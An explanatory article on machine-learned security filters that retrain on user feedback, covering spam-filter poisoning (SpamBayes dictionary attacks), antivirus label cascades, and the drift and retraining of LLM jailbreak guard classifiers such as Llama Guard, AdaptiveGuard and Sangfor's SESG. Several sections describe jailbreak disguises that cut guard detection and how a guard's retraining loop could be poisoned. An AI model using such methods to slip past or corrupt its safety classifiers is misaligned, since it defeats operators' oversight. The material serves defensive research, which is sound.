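# Security filters that learn from user feedback, and how attackers exploit the learning

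## How a filter learns from its users, and where an attacker can enter

A security filter is a program that inspects what enters a system, such as email, files or requests to a chatbot, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Engineers build many of these filters with machine learning, using a large collection of examples labeled harmful or harmless to train the filter to recognize the features that go with each label. Spammers and malware authors keep changing what they send, so operators repeatedly retrain their filters on new examples. Many of those examples come from the filter's users, and some come from attackers.

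Researchers have studied this weakness since the mid-2000s, and much of their vocabulary comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) wrote that machine learning became a basic tool of computer security because it adapts quickly, but "that adaptability is also a vulnerability". An opponent who can design some of the training data can cause the system to learn the wrong rules. A filter is adaptive in this sense if its decisions change with the data it receives after deployment, as happens with spam filters, malware detectors and some of the classifiers that screen conversations with language models.

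### Two kinds of error, and who pays for them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless. A classifier that also blocks the inputs it labels harmful is a filter. A typical spam filter gives each message a score, then sends it to the spam folder if the score is above a threshold and to the inbox if it is below. Legitimate email is called ham.

The filter can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless input judged harmful, such as a job offer in the spam folder. A false negative is a harmful input judged harmless, such as a fake bank notice in the inbox. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also sends more legitimate mail to the spam folder, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error therefore requires a better filter.

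An unwanted advertisement that gets through the filter briefly annoys its recipient, but a phishing message (one that tricks people into giving up passwords or money) can do far more harm. In *The War Against Spam*, an early account of how Google filtered Gmail, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen therefore suggested giving phishing errors more weight. A false positive hurts the sender as well as the recipient, and often neither finds out. According to a Microsoft blog post, *The Merits and Hazards of Two-Point Filtering*, most users want spam kept away from them but care even more about keeping valid mail out of quarantine.

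Attackers can also benefit from either kind of error. Barreno and colleagues give the examples of a virus author, who wants false negatives, and an unscrupulous merchant, who would like a security system to mistake a competitor's customers for intruders and turn them away.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a simple spam filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 ham messages. The word "parcel" occurs in 10 of the spam messages and 40 of the ham messages. The filter scores a word by dividing the share of spam that contains it by the sum of that share and the share of ham that contains it. The score for "parcel" is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, so a message about a parcel looks like ham.

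Now a new scam arrives about an undelivered parcel. The filter lets it into the inbox, and sixty recipients click "report spam". Each click gives the message a label, which is the verdict attached to a training example, whoever or whatever supplied it. The operator retrains the filter with the sixty new examples. "Parcel" now occurs in 70 of 1,060 spam messages and still in 40 of 1,000 ham messages, so its score rises to about 0.62. The new version starts sending the scam to the spam folder, but it also gives a higher score to a genuine courier's notices. If sixty of that courier's customers mark their notices "not spam", the next retraining lowers the word's score to about 0.41.

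In the retraining loop, the filter classifies a message, a person or program labels it, and the operator retrains the filter using that label. The new version then classifies the next message. The training calculation does not take into account who supplied a label or why.

Real filters weigh many thousands of features together, but they depend on their examples in the same way. Barreno and colleagues write the usual training procedure as a search for the classifier f that minimises

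Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f).

The sum has one term for each training example, including those an attacker wrote. In each term, x is the input, y is its label and ℓ is a penalty for predicting the label wrongly. The term ρ(f) penalises complicated classifiers, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

Operators update their filters at very different rates. Some retrain from time to time on accumulated old and new data, while others use online learning, which trains the filter continuously. Gmail, as Taylor and colleagues described it, classified messages with learned rules and also kept a running reputation for each sending address and domain. It computed this reputation from the amounts of spam and legitimate mail each had sent, as judged by both users' clicks and the automatic classifier. A sender's reputation could change very quickly, and mail from senders with very low reputations went straight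 to spam.

### Where the labels come from, and who could forge them

The buttons are the most visible source of feedback. According to Google's current help page, *Report spam in Gmail*, Google receives a copy of any message that users report or move into the spam folder, and Gmail gets better at identifying similar mail as they report more. Anyone with an account can press these buttons, and Taylor and colleagues found spammers creating thousands of accounts by program. Google asked new users to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for machines, but the spammers passed the puzzles to human solvers, some of whom didn't know whom they were working for. The spammers used these accounts to send spam, but such accounts can also vote on whether messages are spam, and spammers later ran voting campaigns against Gmail's filter.

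Most users never press either button, and the simplest way to interpret their silence is to label an inbox message as ham if nobody complains about it. Google's engineers saw that when fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, a careless choice of training examples can include most of that spam with the label "not spam". The problem is worse in the spam folder, which many users hardly ever check, so a wrongly blocked message can stay among the confirmed spam indefinitely. The engineers used rules of thumb to select examples and reduce the problem. A spammer benefits from every recipient who doesn't bother to report, without having to forge anything, and could also add accounts that never report.

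An operator can also ask users directly whether a message is spam. ClickZ's *Hotmail's People Factor Sets the Rules* reported that Microsoft's Hotmail had a panel of users who said whether they believed particular messages were spam. An attacker has to be on such a panel to influence it, which is much harder than pressing a button in their own inbox.

Paid analysts are harder still to corrupt. Barreno and colleagues observe that careful hand labelling sometimes makes it safe to assume that the attacker cannot choose the label. But the attacker still chooses the message, and an analyst who correctly marks it as spam adds all its words to the training set, including any innocent ones the attacker planted.

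A filter can also learn from its own verdicts. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, can train its statistical component without any user involvement. By default, it learns a message as ham if the message scores below 0.1, and as spam if it scores above 12.0, with at least three of those points from the header and three from the body. These scores exclude the statistical component's own points, so that it doesn't learn from its own judgments. The ham label is still less well protected than the spam label, because anyone can write a message that triggers no rules, and such a message scores zero and is learned as ham.

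Malware researchers call such labels pseudo-labels. *ADAPT* (2025) proposes a way to use them on malware and describes how they fail. As the incoming files change, the model's predictions become less reliable, and training on the wrong ones reinforces the errors. This is called self-poisoning, and it can happen without an attacker. *LFreeDA* (2025), a competing method for Windows malware, avoids repeated self-training because errors can spread rapidly when the change is severe.

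Finally, a filter maker can copy verdicts from other companies. Antivirus vendors share a lot, partly through VirusTotal, a website that runs an uploaded file through many vendors' scanners. The Russian vendor Kaspersky Lab once tested how much its rivals relied on each other's verdicts. According to WeLiveSecurity's *kaspersky virus total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a post from the rival vendor ESET, Kaspersky made twenty harmless programs, created fake detections for ten of them and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. Ten days later, up to 14 other vendors also detected files that Kaspersky had falsely flagged. Several of those vendors flagged only one or two files, and in at least one case the verdict was merely "suspicious" and came only from the company's online scanner.

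Another Russian vendor, Dr.Web, ran a similar experiment. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told it they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway. A week later half the products did, although Dr.Web itself never had. Reuters reported in 2015, citing anonymous former employees, that Kaspersky had gone beyond experiments and used false detections to sabotage competitors. Eugene Kaspersky, the company's head, denied it, and Sharov doubted it. The sabotage remains an allegation, but the two experiments show that anyone with a trusted name can forge a label that others will repeat.

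Vendors had an incentive to copy each other's detections. In *Cascading false positives*, a joint statement on Securelist, analysts from Kaspersky and ESET agreed that the cascade seriously biases comparative tests of antivirus products. If testers classify a file as malware because several scanners flag it, a vendor that correctly leaves the file alone gets a lower score.

### The taxonomy of attacks

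In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes, and the 2010 paper extended the scheme. The first axis is influence. A "causative" attack changes the classifier through its training data, while an "exploratory" attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes the classifier already makes. Most people now call causative attacks poisoning, and call exploratory attacks evasion when they aim to get a harmful input through. The second axis is the security violation, where an integrity attack gets harmful inputs through and an availability attack gets harmless ones blocked. The third is specificity, which is whether the attacker targets one particular message or a broad class of them.

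Two choices on each of three axes make eight classes. For email they look like this:

| | Targeted | Indiscriminate |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, integrity | A spammer sends harmless mail made from the words of one planned advertisement, so that the retrained filter lets the advertisement in. | The spammer has many versions of the advertisement and needs the filter to accept any one of them. |
| Causative, availability | An attacker sends spam with the likely wording of one expected message, so that the filter learns to block that message. | An attacker sends spam full of everyday words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail. |
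| Exploratory, integrity | A spammer rewords or misspells one chosen advertisement until it reaches the inbox. | A spammer tries such changes on many advertisements and sends whichever gets through. |
| Exploratory, availability | An attacker puts one person's address on a spam run as the sender, and the bounces and angry replies bury that person's inbox. | An attacker does the same to any of several people in an organisation. |

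The 2010 paper illustrates the first row with a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", that uses the same set of words as the innocent advice "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur cannot tell them apart, so if it learns that the advice is ham, it also learns to accept the pitch. The spammer's main difficulty is timing, because the filter has to retrain on the decoys before the real campaign starts. Words that strongly suggest spam, such as "Viagra", are also harder to make look legitimate this way.

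Several of the same researchers had by then demonstrated an attack of the kind in the second row, making the SpamBayes filter block its users' legitimate mail. Attacks of the kind in the last row are rare against learning systems. Barreno and colleagues suspect that someone who only wants to cause disruption, and cannot influence the training, can find easier ways to do it.

Each axis is a spectrum, as the 2010 paper says, especially specificity, so the boundaries are less sharp than a table suggests. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues defined an availability attack as anything that caused so many false positives and false negatives that the system became unusable. By 2010 they tied the term mainly to false positives. The narrower definition is more useful for filters because it separates attackers who want mail blocked from those who want it delivered.

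### Poisoning, evasion, drift and honest mistakes

Training relies on the stationarity assumption, which holds that training examples and later inputs follow the same distribution. Without it, good performance on old mail would be weak evidence of good performance on new mail. Real data often violate the assumption even without an attacker. Barreno and colleagues point out that an attacker with some control over the training data or the later inputs can easily violate it, and they treat this as the central problem of the whole subject.

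They model the contest between defender and attacker as a game. The defender first chooses a training procedure. In an exploratory attack, the attacker then chooses only the inputs that the trained classifier will face. In a causative attack, the attacker also influences the data from which the classifier learns. The defender's loss is the total penalty for the classifier's errors on the later inputs.

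Evasion means crafting an input that the filter misjudges, such as a misspelled advertisement, without changing the filter. Poisoning means supplying data or labels that teach the filter something wrong, which affects messages the attacker never touched. One email can do both. If a misspelled advertisement gets through and the recipient doesn't report it, the filter may learn from it as an example of legitimate mail.

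Drift is change over time in the inputs a filter sees, whether natural or caused by attackers. People start writing about a new product, shops change their newsletters, and spammers change their pitch. Taylor and colleagues saw the source and content of a dedicated phishing campaign change by the hour. Retraining is the usual remedy for both drift and evasion, but it also gives attackers a chance to poison the filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this risk in detectors that guard industrial plants. These detectors often retrain on operating data because a plant's normal readings drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to overlook a real attack later.

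Label noise, or unintentional labelling mistakes, is harder to tell from poisoning because the data can look the same. Some apparent mistakes are differences of opinion. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007) deals with messages that could reasonably count as either spam or good mail and on which users often disagree. For example, one subscriber may read a newsletter that another has forgotten signing up for.

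Users mislabel a lot of email. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) cites studies in which people asked to classify email got 3 to 7 percent wrong. Labels from a "report spam" button may be worse where the operator treats unreported mail as legitimate. The best filters of the time were more accurate than the people correcting them, with error rates below 0.5 percent when they learned from accurate labels.

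Which mistake is more common seems to depend on who is judging. Cormack and Kołcz compared the verdicts of volunteers on a website with careful reference labels for 80,476 messages from a public collection. They found that the volunteers labeled about 10.5 percent of the legitimate messages as spam and about 4.2 percent of the spam as legitimate. According to the Microsoft blog post, ordinary users seemed to err the other way, very often letting spam pass as legitimate and less often condemning legitimate mail. The volunteers were reading strangers' email, mostly from the energy company Enron, which may explain why so much of it looked unwanted.

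Users' labeling mistakes can damage a filter even without an attacker. Sculley and Cormack's *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (2008) found that filters with near-perfect results on accurate labels could perform much worse, or fail, on labels with realistic errors. Natural mistakes did more harm than artificial errors added by the experimenters, plausibly because people tend to mislabel the same kinds of message, while random errors partly cancel out. An attacker trying to poison the filter would also want to concentrate errors on particular kinds of message.

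Noise in users' labels can also hide an attack. Cormack and Kołcz calculate that when 6 percent of labels are wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5 percent will appear to err between 5.5 and 6.5 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 1 percent will appear to err between 5 and 7 percent of the time. An operator who checks the filter only against users' labels could therefore miss an attack that had doubled the filter's error rate.

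The poisoning rate is the share of the training examples that the attacker supplied or shaped. An early theoretical result by Kearns and Li, summarised by Barreno and colleagues, gives a worst-case limit on the poisoning rate a learner can tolerate. If a learner's target error rate is at most ε, an attacker who fully controls at least ε/(1 + ε) of the examples can in general prevent it from meeting that target. For a target of 1 percent error, that is just under 1 percent of the data. The result assumes a formal model of learning that many practical filters don't fit, and a real spammer rarely has full control over training examples, so it is better read as a warning about ambitious accuracy targets than as a forecast.

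### The names in use now

NIST's 2025 taxonomy keeps most of the Berkeley scheme under newer names. In it, Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks by stage, with poisoning during training and evasion during deployment, when the model is in use. They keep integrity and availability as attacker's goals and add privacy, for attacks that extract training data or details of the model. Availability is again a broad term, covering any disruption of other users' timely and reliable access to the system, including attacks that simply make the model slow and expensive to run.

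The old specificity axis is now used mostly to divide poisoning attacks into types. Availability poisoning degrades a model on everything, while targeted poisoning changes its verdict on a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as a particular phrase or pattern, which the attacker later puts into any input that needs to pass. The 2006 and 2010 papers did not treat backdoor poisoning as a separate class. The taxonomy also classifies attacks by whether the attacker controls the labels. If not, the attack is clean-label poisoning. NIST gives the example of a malware classifier. Anybody can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or another outside method will label it.

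Dividing attacks by whether they occur in training or in use suits a model that its makers train once and then release. It suits a filter that keeps learning less well, because every message the filter handles may also become training data. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that an online learner changes its predictions over time by definition, which gives an adversary a chance to shape the change, and that a gradual attack may be difficult to detect. NIST's short list of real-world poisoning supports their point. It includes Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware classification on VirusTotal, and in all three cases the attackers began after release and relied on the system to keep updating.

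## What retraining gains against attackers who keep changing

A filter that never retrains is safe from poisoning after release, but it gets worse as the messages, files or prompts it sees change. The first spam filters were rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as one that blocked any message with a certain phrase in the subject line. A spammer could change the phrase in minutes, and an engineer then had to notice and write another rule. Filters that learned from examples took over much of this work. Gmail's early filter still had some hand-written rules, but Taylor and colleagues explain that because it also learned from examples, engineers didn't have to decide how to combine a message's features or how much to trust each one.

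The patterns a filter has learned also go out of date. When email services began checking whether a message came from the domain it claimed, spammers started sending from reputable free services, whose mail passes the check. Taylor and colleagues wrote that during a concentrated campaign, a filter has to adapt quickly from fairly few examples.

### Why a fixed filter decays

Attackers can disguise a familiar harm, for example by misspelling words in a spam advertisement for pills. New kinds of harm also appear, often in ordinary language, and a filter that has never seen them is unlikely to block them. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, found both problems in the traffic of a commercial guard classifier, a separate model that screens a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content. Some prompts hid dangerous requests in classical Chinese. Others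 asked for help with gambling in plain words, and the guard let many through because its training had not covered gambling.

Disguising a harmful prompt can be enough to get it past a good classifier. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, gave 100 harmful prompts in plain language to Llama Guard, a widely used classifier from Meta, and it detected 72 percent of them. They then rewrote the same prompts using three known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce content it would normally refuse. Detection fell to 50 percent when they put the request inside a template of innocent-looking instructions, to 20 percent when they put it inside program code, and to 12 percent when they put it in a standard text encoding.

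Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly such a detector becomes outdated. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dating from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 percent to 5.5 percent.

Malware researchers have much longer records, and they usually report results as an F1 score. This combines precision P, the share of flagged items that really are harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags:

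F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Researchers often multiply the F1 score by 100. If a detector flags 100 apps, 80 of which are malware, and misses another 80 malicious apps, its precision (P) is 0.8, its recall (R) is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 62 on this scale.

In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained six kinds of detector only on the 2013 apps. Using features such as the permissions each app requests, the detectors had F1 scores of about 90 on apps from 2014. Their scores averaged about 40 on apps from 2016 and 2017 and about 30 on apps from 2018 to 2025, with large swings from year to year.

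Attackers caused only part of this. Harmless apps also changed, in some respects more than the malware did, probably because developers adopted new versions of Android and new programming tools. The old detectors still gave the malicious app the higher score roughly 80 to 85 percent of the time when comparing one malicious and one harmless app from the later years. Some of the loss may therefore come from a threshold that no longer suited the scores. An operator could move the threshold without retraining, but would still need some fresh labels to know where to put it.

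### What fresh labels recover

Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, compared a Windows malware detector trained once with one retrained every month on fully labeled new files. They set both to flag 1 percent of harmless files by mistake. On average, the fixed detector caught 56.6 percent of the malware and the retrained one caught 86.7 percent. This difference may overstate the usual benefit, because the data change abruptly between 2017 and 2018, where two collections with different sampling methods were joined. In their Android data the gain was smaller, from 74.9 to 82.2 percent for one type of detector.

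Nobody can label every new file by hand. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store, while an average company can review about 80. Researchers therefore use active learning, in which a program picks the files whose labels are likely to help most, such as those the detector is least sure about. When Minnei and colleagues labeled only 10 percent of the new Windows files, using the best selection method they tried, the detector caught 85.5 percent of the malware, almost as much as with full labeling. It caught 79.0 percent when the same number of files were chosen at random.

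But 10 percent of 10,000 apps is 1,000 a day, far more than the 80 a company could label. A budget of 1 percent, or 100 apps a day, is closer to that limit. With this budget, the best method on Android achieved about half the gain from labeling every app, catching 78.6 percent of the malware.

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, improved detection with few labels by training a detector to represent similar apps as nearby points. The system can then flag apps unlike any in the training set and send them to an analyst. In tests on apps up to 2018, with 200 labels a month, or roughly one app in twenty, the detector missed 9 percent of the malware, against 14 percent for the best earlier method. Its false positive rate was also lower, at 0.48 percent against 0.86. It did better partly because it chose samples from the malware family causing the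 most misses, which helped it recover quickly from a sudden surge in that family.

Kamol and colleagues tried the same method on their longer record, with 400 labels a month. It scored 87 on apps from 2016 and 2017 and 70.5 on those from 2018 to 2025, roughly double what the fixed detectors scored. Retraining greatly slowed the decay but did not stop it. The choice of method also mattered a great deal. With the same number of labels, an older method called CADE scored only about 21 on the later apps, worse than the detectors that never retrained.

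These experiments assume accurate labels. In place of real analysts, Chen and colleagues used the verdicts VirusTotal's scanners had reached by the time of the study, often years after the apps appeared. A real analyst in the first days of an outbreak would probably make more mistakes.

### When a filter labels its own examples

One way around the shortage of labels is to let the filter supply them. *DroidEvolver* (2019) presented an Android malware detector that updates itself without human involvement. The detector keeps a pool of five models and uses their combined classification of a new app as the label. *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2021) retested it after removing biases from the original evaluation. The detector's performance fell quickly as, in the paper's words, the model "poisons itself".

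If a malware detector that learns from its own labels confidently judges the first sample of a new malware family harmless, it becomes even more confident that the next sample is harmless. Kan and colleagues built a more robust version, DroidEvolver++, and still considered the approach promising as long as only high-quality labels enter the training set.

Minnei and colleagues found the same problem in the Windows detector. When it was retrained on its own most confident labels, covering a tenth of the new files, it caught 52.1 percent of the malware, compared with 56.6 percent without retraining. When it was retrained on its labels for 80 percent of the files, it caught 48.1 percent. Its own labels helped only when combined with human ones, and mainly when analysts could label no more than about 2 percent of the files.

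Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector every week on its own verdicts and used no human labels after the first month. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it missed 0.3 percent of jailbreaks, while a detector that was not retrained missed about 4 percent. Retraining on correct labels for every prompt did no better.

The most likely explanation is that the jailbreak detector started with very few errors to reinforce, while the fixed Windows detector missed more than four in ten malicious files. The jailbreaks also changed slowly. About 3,000 of the 3,900 came from 76 templates, sampled according to their popularity on a website and combined with different harmful requests. A template that a detector recognized one week would often appear again the next.

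The self-trained detector's advantage disappeared under less favorable conditions. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month, it missed 2.5 percent of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1 percent, while the fixed detector missed 2.0 percent. Against two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak absent from its training data, the self-trained detector caught only 10 and 14 percent of the prompts that worked. A separate monitor, which tested whether a suspicious prompt could also make a language model answer other harmful questions, caught 51 and 79 percent of them. The monitor did better because it tested a prompt's effect, which doesn't require earlier examples of similar prompts.

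The experiment also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or adapt to it. It shows that self-labeling can keep up with gradual drift, but it gives little evidence about an attacker who sends prompts in order to change the detector.

### Learning from prompts that look unfamiliar

Yang and colleagues designed AdaptiveGuard to recognize new jailbreaks and learn from them immediately. It uses a small language model with 137 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The system classifies each prompt as safe or unsafe and separately checks whether the prompt looks unfamiliar.

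For the second check, the system converts the prompt x into a list of numbers, f(x), taken from inside the model. It then measures the distance from this point to the average safe training prompt and to the average unsafe one:

d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)].

Here μ is the average for one of the two classes, and Σ describes how much the training prompts vary in each direction, so a deviation counts for less in directions where the prompts vary a lot. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the system treats the prompt as unfamiliar and uses it for an update. In the best setting, 99 percent of the training prompts fell below the threshold.

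In a test with ten kinds of disguise, the check flagged 95.5 percent of the jailbreaks. The researchers then updated AdaptiveGuard on one flagged prompt at a time. It typically reached its best detection rate for a new jailbreak after two updates, although the hardest took 38. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, typically needed four. AdaptiveGuard kept its earlier performance on ordinary prompts, with an F1 score that stayed at about 85.

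However, all the prompts in the update experiment were jailbreaks, and the researchers measured false positives only on ordinary prompts. One of the ten disguises was translation into Zulu. A guard that learned to block everything in Zulu would have scored perfectly on that part of the test but been useless to Zulu speakers.

The check also depends on a new threat looking different from the training data. Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats from real traffic, and for two of them its detector never triggered an update. Both were misinformation, one about which country a territory belongs to and the other about physical dangers. A false claim inside an everyday question looks much like the harmless prompts in the training data, so the detector classified it as familiar. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on the territorial claims was 18.8.

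### A guard that retrains in production

The guard classifier in that comparison belongs to Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated it mainly through a system called Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG). The classifier has 1.7 billion parameters, and the first version in the study learned from about 200,000 examples.

Each round starts with Sangfor's security team collecting new jailbreaks from customers, internal exercises, research papers and online forums. The team learns of new categories of harm mainly through customer complaints, for instance when a bank notices the guard letting gambling requests through. A program also searches the traffic for conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the training data. It groups similar ones and sends any group of at least 30 to the team, which decides whether the group is a new harm, a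 harmless change in what users talk about, or noise. Once the team confirms a threat, it writes a description and attaches at least 30 examples.

Language models then turn this evidence into about 4,000 synthetic training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak, the models work out the rules of the disguise and apply them to plain requests drawn from more than 100,000 that the team has already labeled. For a new category of harm, they imitate the examples and also write harmless prompts on the same subject, such as advice against gambling. The harmless half teaches the guard that neither classical Chinese nor the topic of gambling is harmful in itself. Rapid Response, an earlier method for guard classifiers, also generates many attacks from a few observed ones.

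A second stage checks the labels and removes examples that would teach the guard little. It runs the current guard eight times on each example and keeps every one that the guard ever gets wrong or is unsure about. It keeps only some of the easy examples, with more from whichever group, harmful or harmless, the guard already handles well. These balance the difficult examples, because the guard's mistakes on a new threat tend to be of one kind, either missing harmful prompts or blocking harmless ones. The original guard caught only 43 percent of harmful gambling prompts, and it wrongly blocked 67 percent of harmless role-play prompts. Training only on the difficult examples lowered the final F1 scores by about nine points.

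The system then trains a fresh model on the examples it has kept from this round and all earlier ones. Fixed rules decide what happens next:

- If the F1 score on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new data and tries again.
- If the score is at least 95 and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points, Sangfor can release the new version.
- In all other cases, the system gives the model an extra stage of training, which penalizes missed threats more than false alarms, and tests it again.

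If a threat fails twice, the security team takes over.

A round of retraining takes about 16 hours, including about two hours of human work. The extra training stage adds eight hours. Sangfor's team used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat and could handle at most three or four a month. Between April and June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was a jailbreak in a language that had little training data and that the models writing the synthetic examples also handled poorly.

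Ming and colleagues report the guard's F1 scores on six of these threats, in the order in which it learned them:

| Threat | Original guard | Just before its own round | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese disguise | 72.68 | 72.68 | 96.65 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.56 | 24.62 | 98.98 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 60.96 | 70.00 | 99.21 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 59.97 | 98.61 |
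| Role-play disguise | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 |
| Mathematical disguise | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 |

The middle column is the best evidence that the guard needed to learn from each threat. After three rounds on other threats, its score had risen by less than eight points. One round on gambling then added almost 39. An F1 score of 98.98 means that precision and recall were both at least about 98 percent, so the guard did not achieve this by blocking everything on the subject.

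The gains lasted, and the retraining did little damage elsewhere. After six rounds, the guard still scored at least 96 on every threat in the table. On six public safety tests, it scored higher than the original version or at most a point lower. It also improved on other researchers' published jailbreaks, which suggests that it had learned more than the wording of Sangfor's examples.

The most dramatic result is for false claims about territory, which Sangfor counts as harmful because its categories follow the content rules of the place where the guard operates. Eight guards from other developers scored between 0 and 27 on this category, possibly because their developers never meant them to block such claims. Adaptation here partly means learning a customer's or a government's rules, which a fixed filter built for somewhere else would lack.

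Ming and colleagues say they kept the human confirmation at the start of each round because it makes the loop "hard to poison". They report no test in which anyone tried to get misleading evidence past the team. If the team approved such evidence, the effect would be large, since 30 examples lead to about 4,000. The later label checks might miss the mistake, because the system derives its standard for harmful and harmless from the same evidence.

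## Getting legitimate mail blocked

Sangfor's team confirms that a threat is real before the guard learns from it. Such a check gives little protection when the attacker's messages really are harmful and everyone labels them correctly. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, by filling spam with ordinary words. All the attack messages were correctly labeled as spam, so SpamBayes learned to associate those words with spam and then misjudged legitimate mail that contained them.

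Getting legitimate mail blocked is a poisoning attack on availability. A spammer benefits if the filter blocks so much legitimate mail that users turn it off or search their spam folders for missing messages, because they see the advertisements either way. A company bidding for a contract might want to keep its rivals' bids from reaching the customer.

Nelson and colleagues imagined an organization that retrains SpamBayes regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. They let the attacker write the body of a message but not its header, and assumed that the organization always labeled the attack messages as spam. The labeling assumption restricts the attacker, who could do other kinds of damage with mail labeled as ham. It is also realistic. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a book chapter about attacks on SpamBayes, notes that an uninformed user would probably recognize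 the attack messages as spam and label them that way.

An organization that trains its filter only on the filter's mistakes is harder to attack, because the attacker's messages must also get past the current filter. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker might manage this, but they did not test it.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes breaks each email into tokens, which are mostly words but also include pieces of the header. It gives each token w a raw score, calculated in the same way as the score for "parcel" in the earlier example:

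P(w) = S(w) / (S(w) + H(w)).

S(w) is the share of training spam that contains the token w, and H(w) is the share of training ham that contains it. A token found only in ham scores 0, and a token found only in spam scores 1.

A raw score that rests on one or two messages is unreliable, so SpamBayes moves it toward a starting value:

f(w) = [s / (s + N(w))] · x + [N(w) / (s + N(w))] · P(w).

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the token, x is the score of a token the filter has never seen, and s is the weight given to x. If x is 0.5 and s is 1, a token that has occurred once, in a spam message, scores 0.75 instead of 1. As the token appears in more messages, x affects its score less.

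To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes the tokens with scores furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, and ignores any with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the scores using Fisher's method, a statistical technique for adding up separate pieces of evidence. It does this once to measure the strength of the evidence for ham and once for spam. The final score is close to 0 if only the evidence for ham is strong, close to 1 if only the evidence for spam is strong, and close to 0.5 if both are strong.

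By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if it scores 0.15 or less, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" if it scores in between. Nelson and colleagues consider an unsure verdict on legitimate mail nearly as bad as a false positive, because the user has to check another folder or sort through the unsure messages in the inbox.

### What a hundred messages do to a word

Suppose SpamBayes has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, with s set to 1 and x to 0.5. The word "turbine" occurs in 20 of the ham messages and none of the spam. Its raw score is 0, which smoothing raises to 0.5/21, or about 0.02, so the filter treats the word as a strong sign of legitimate mail.

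The attacker now sends 101 spam messages that all contain "turbine", and the organization retrains the filter. The word now occurs in 101 of 5,101 spam messages, or 1.98 percent, and still in only 0.4 percent of the ham. Its raw score is 0.0198 / (0.0198 + 0.004). After smoothing, the score is about 0.83, so the filter now counts the word as evidence of spam.

The same 101 messages have much less effect on a common word. The score of a word that occurs in 500 of the 5,000 ham messages rises only to about 0.17, so the word still counts as a sign of ham. The table gives the scores for four words that had never occurred in spam before the attack.

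| Ham messages containing the word | Score before the attack | Score after 101 attack messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.024 | 0.829 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.498 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.166 |

A word now counts as evidence of spam if it appears in less than about 2 percent of the ham, because about 2 percent of the spam contains it. Most words in ordinary mail are rarer than this. They include product names, place names and the technical terms of someone's job, which had been some of the filter's best evidence that a message was legitimate. Words new to the filter get even worse scores, so a legitimate message on a new subject is especially likely to be blocked.

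### The dictionary attack

Spammers had been adding innocent words to their messages for years, usually to get past filters. Security companies disagreed about whether this could also damage the filters themselves. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) pointed out that the companies' opinions tended to match what they sold. Postini, which sold a different kind of filter, warned that users who corrected a word-counting filter's mistakes would teach it to distrust good words. Process Software, which sold a word-counting filter, wrote that such tricks had little if any success.

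Paul Graham, the programmer who popularized word-counting filters, argued in 2002 that spammers would fail because they couldn't know which words to use. The most innocent words in a person's mail, such as friends' names and terms used at work, differ from one recipient to the next. This is a good argument against padding a single advertisement with innocent words, but it is weaker against poisoning, because an attacker who doesn't know which words matter can send all of them.

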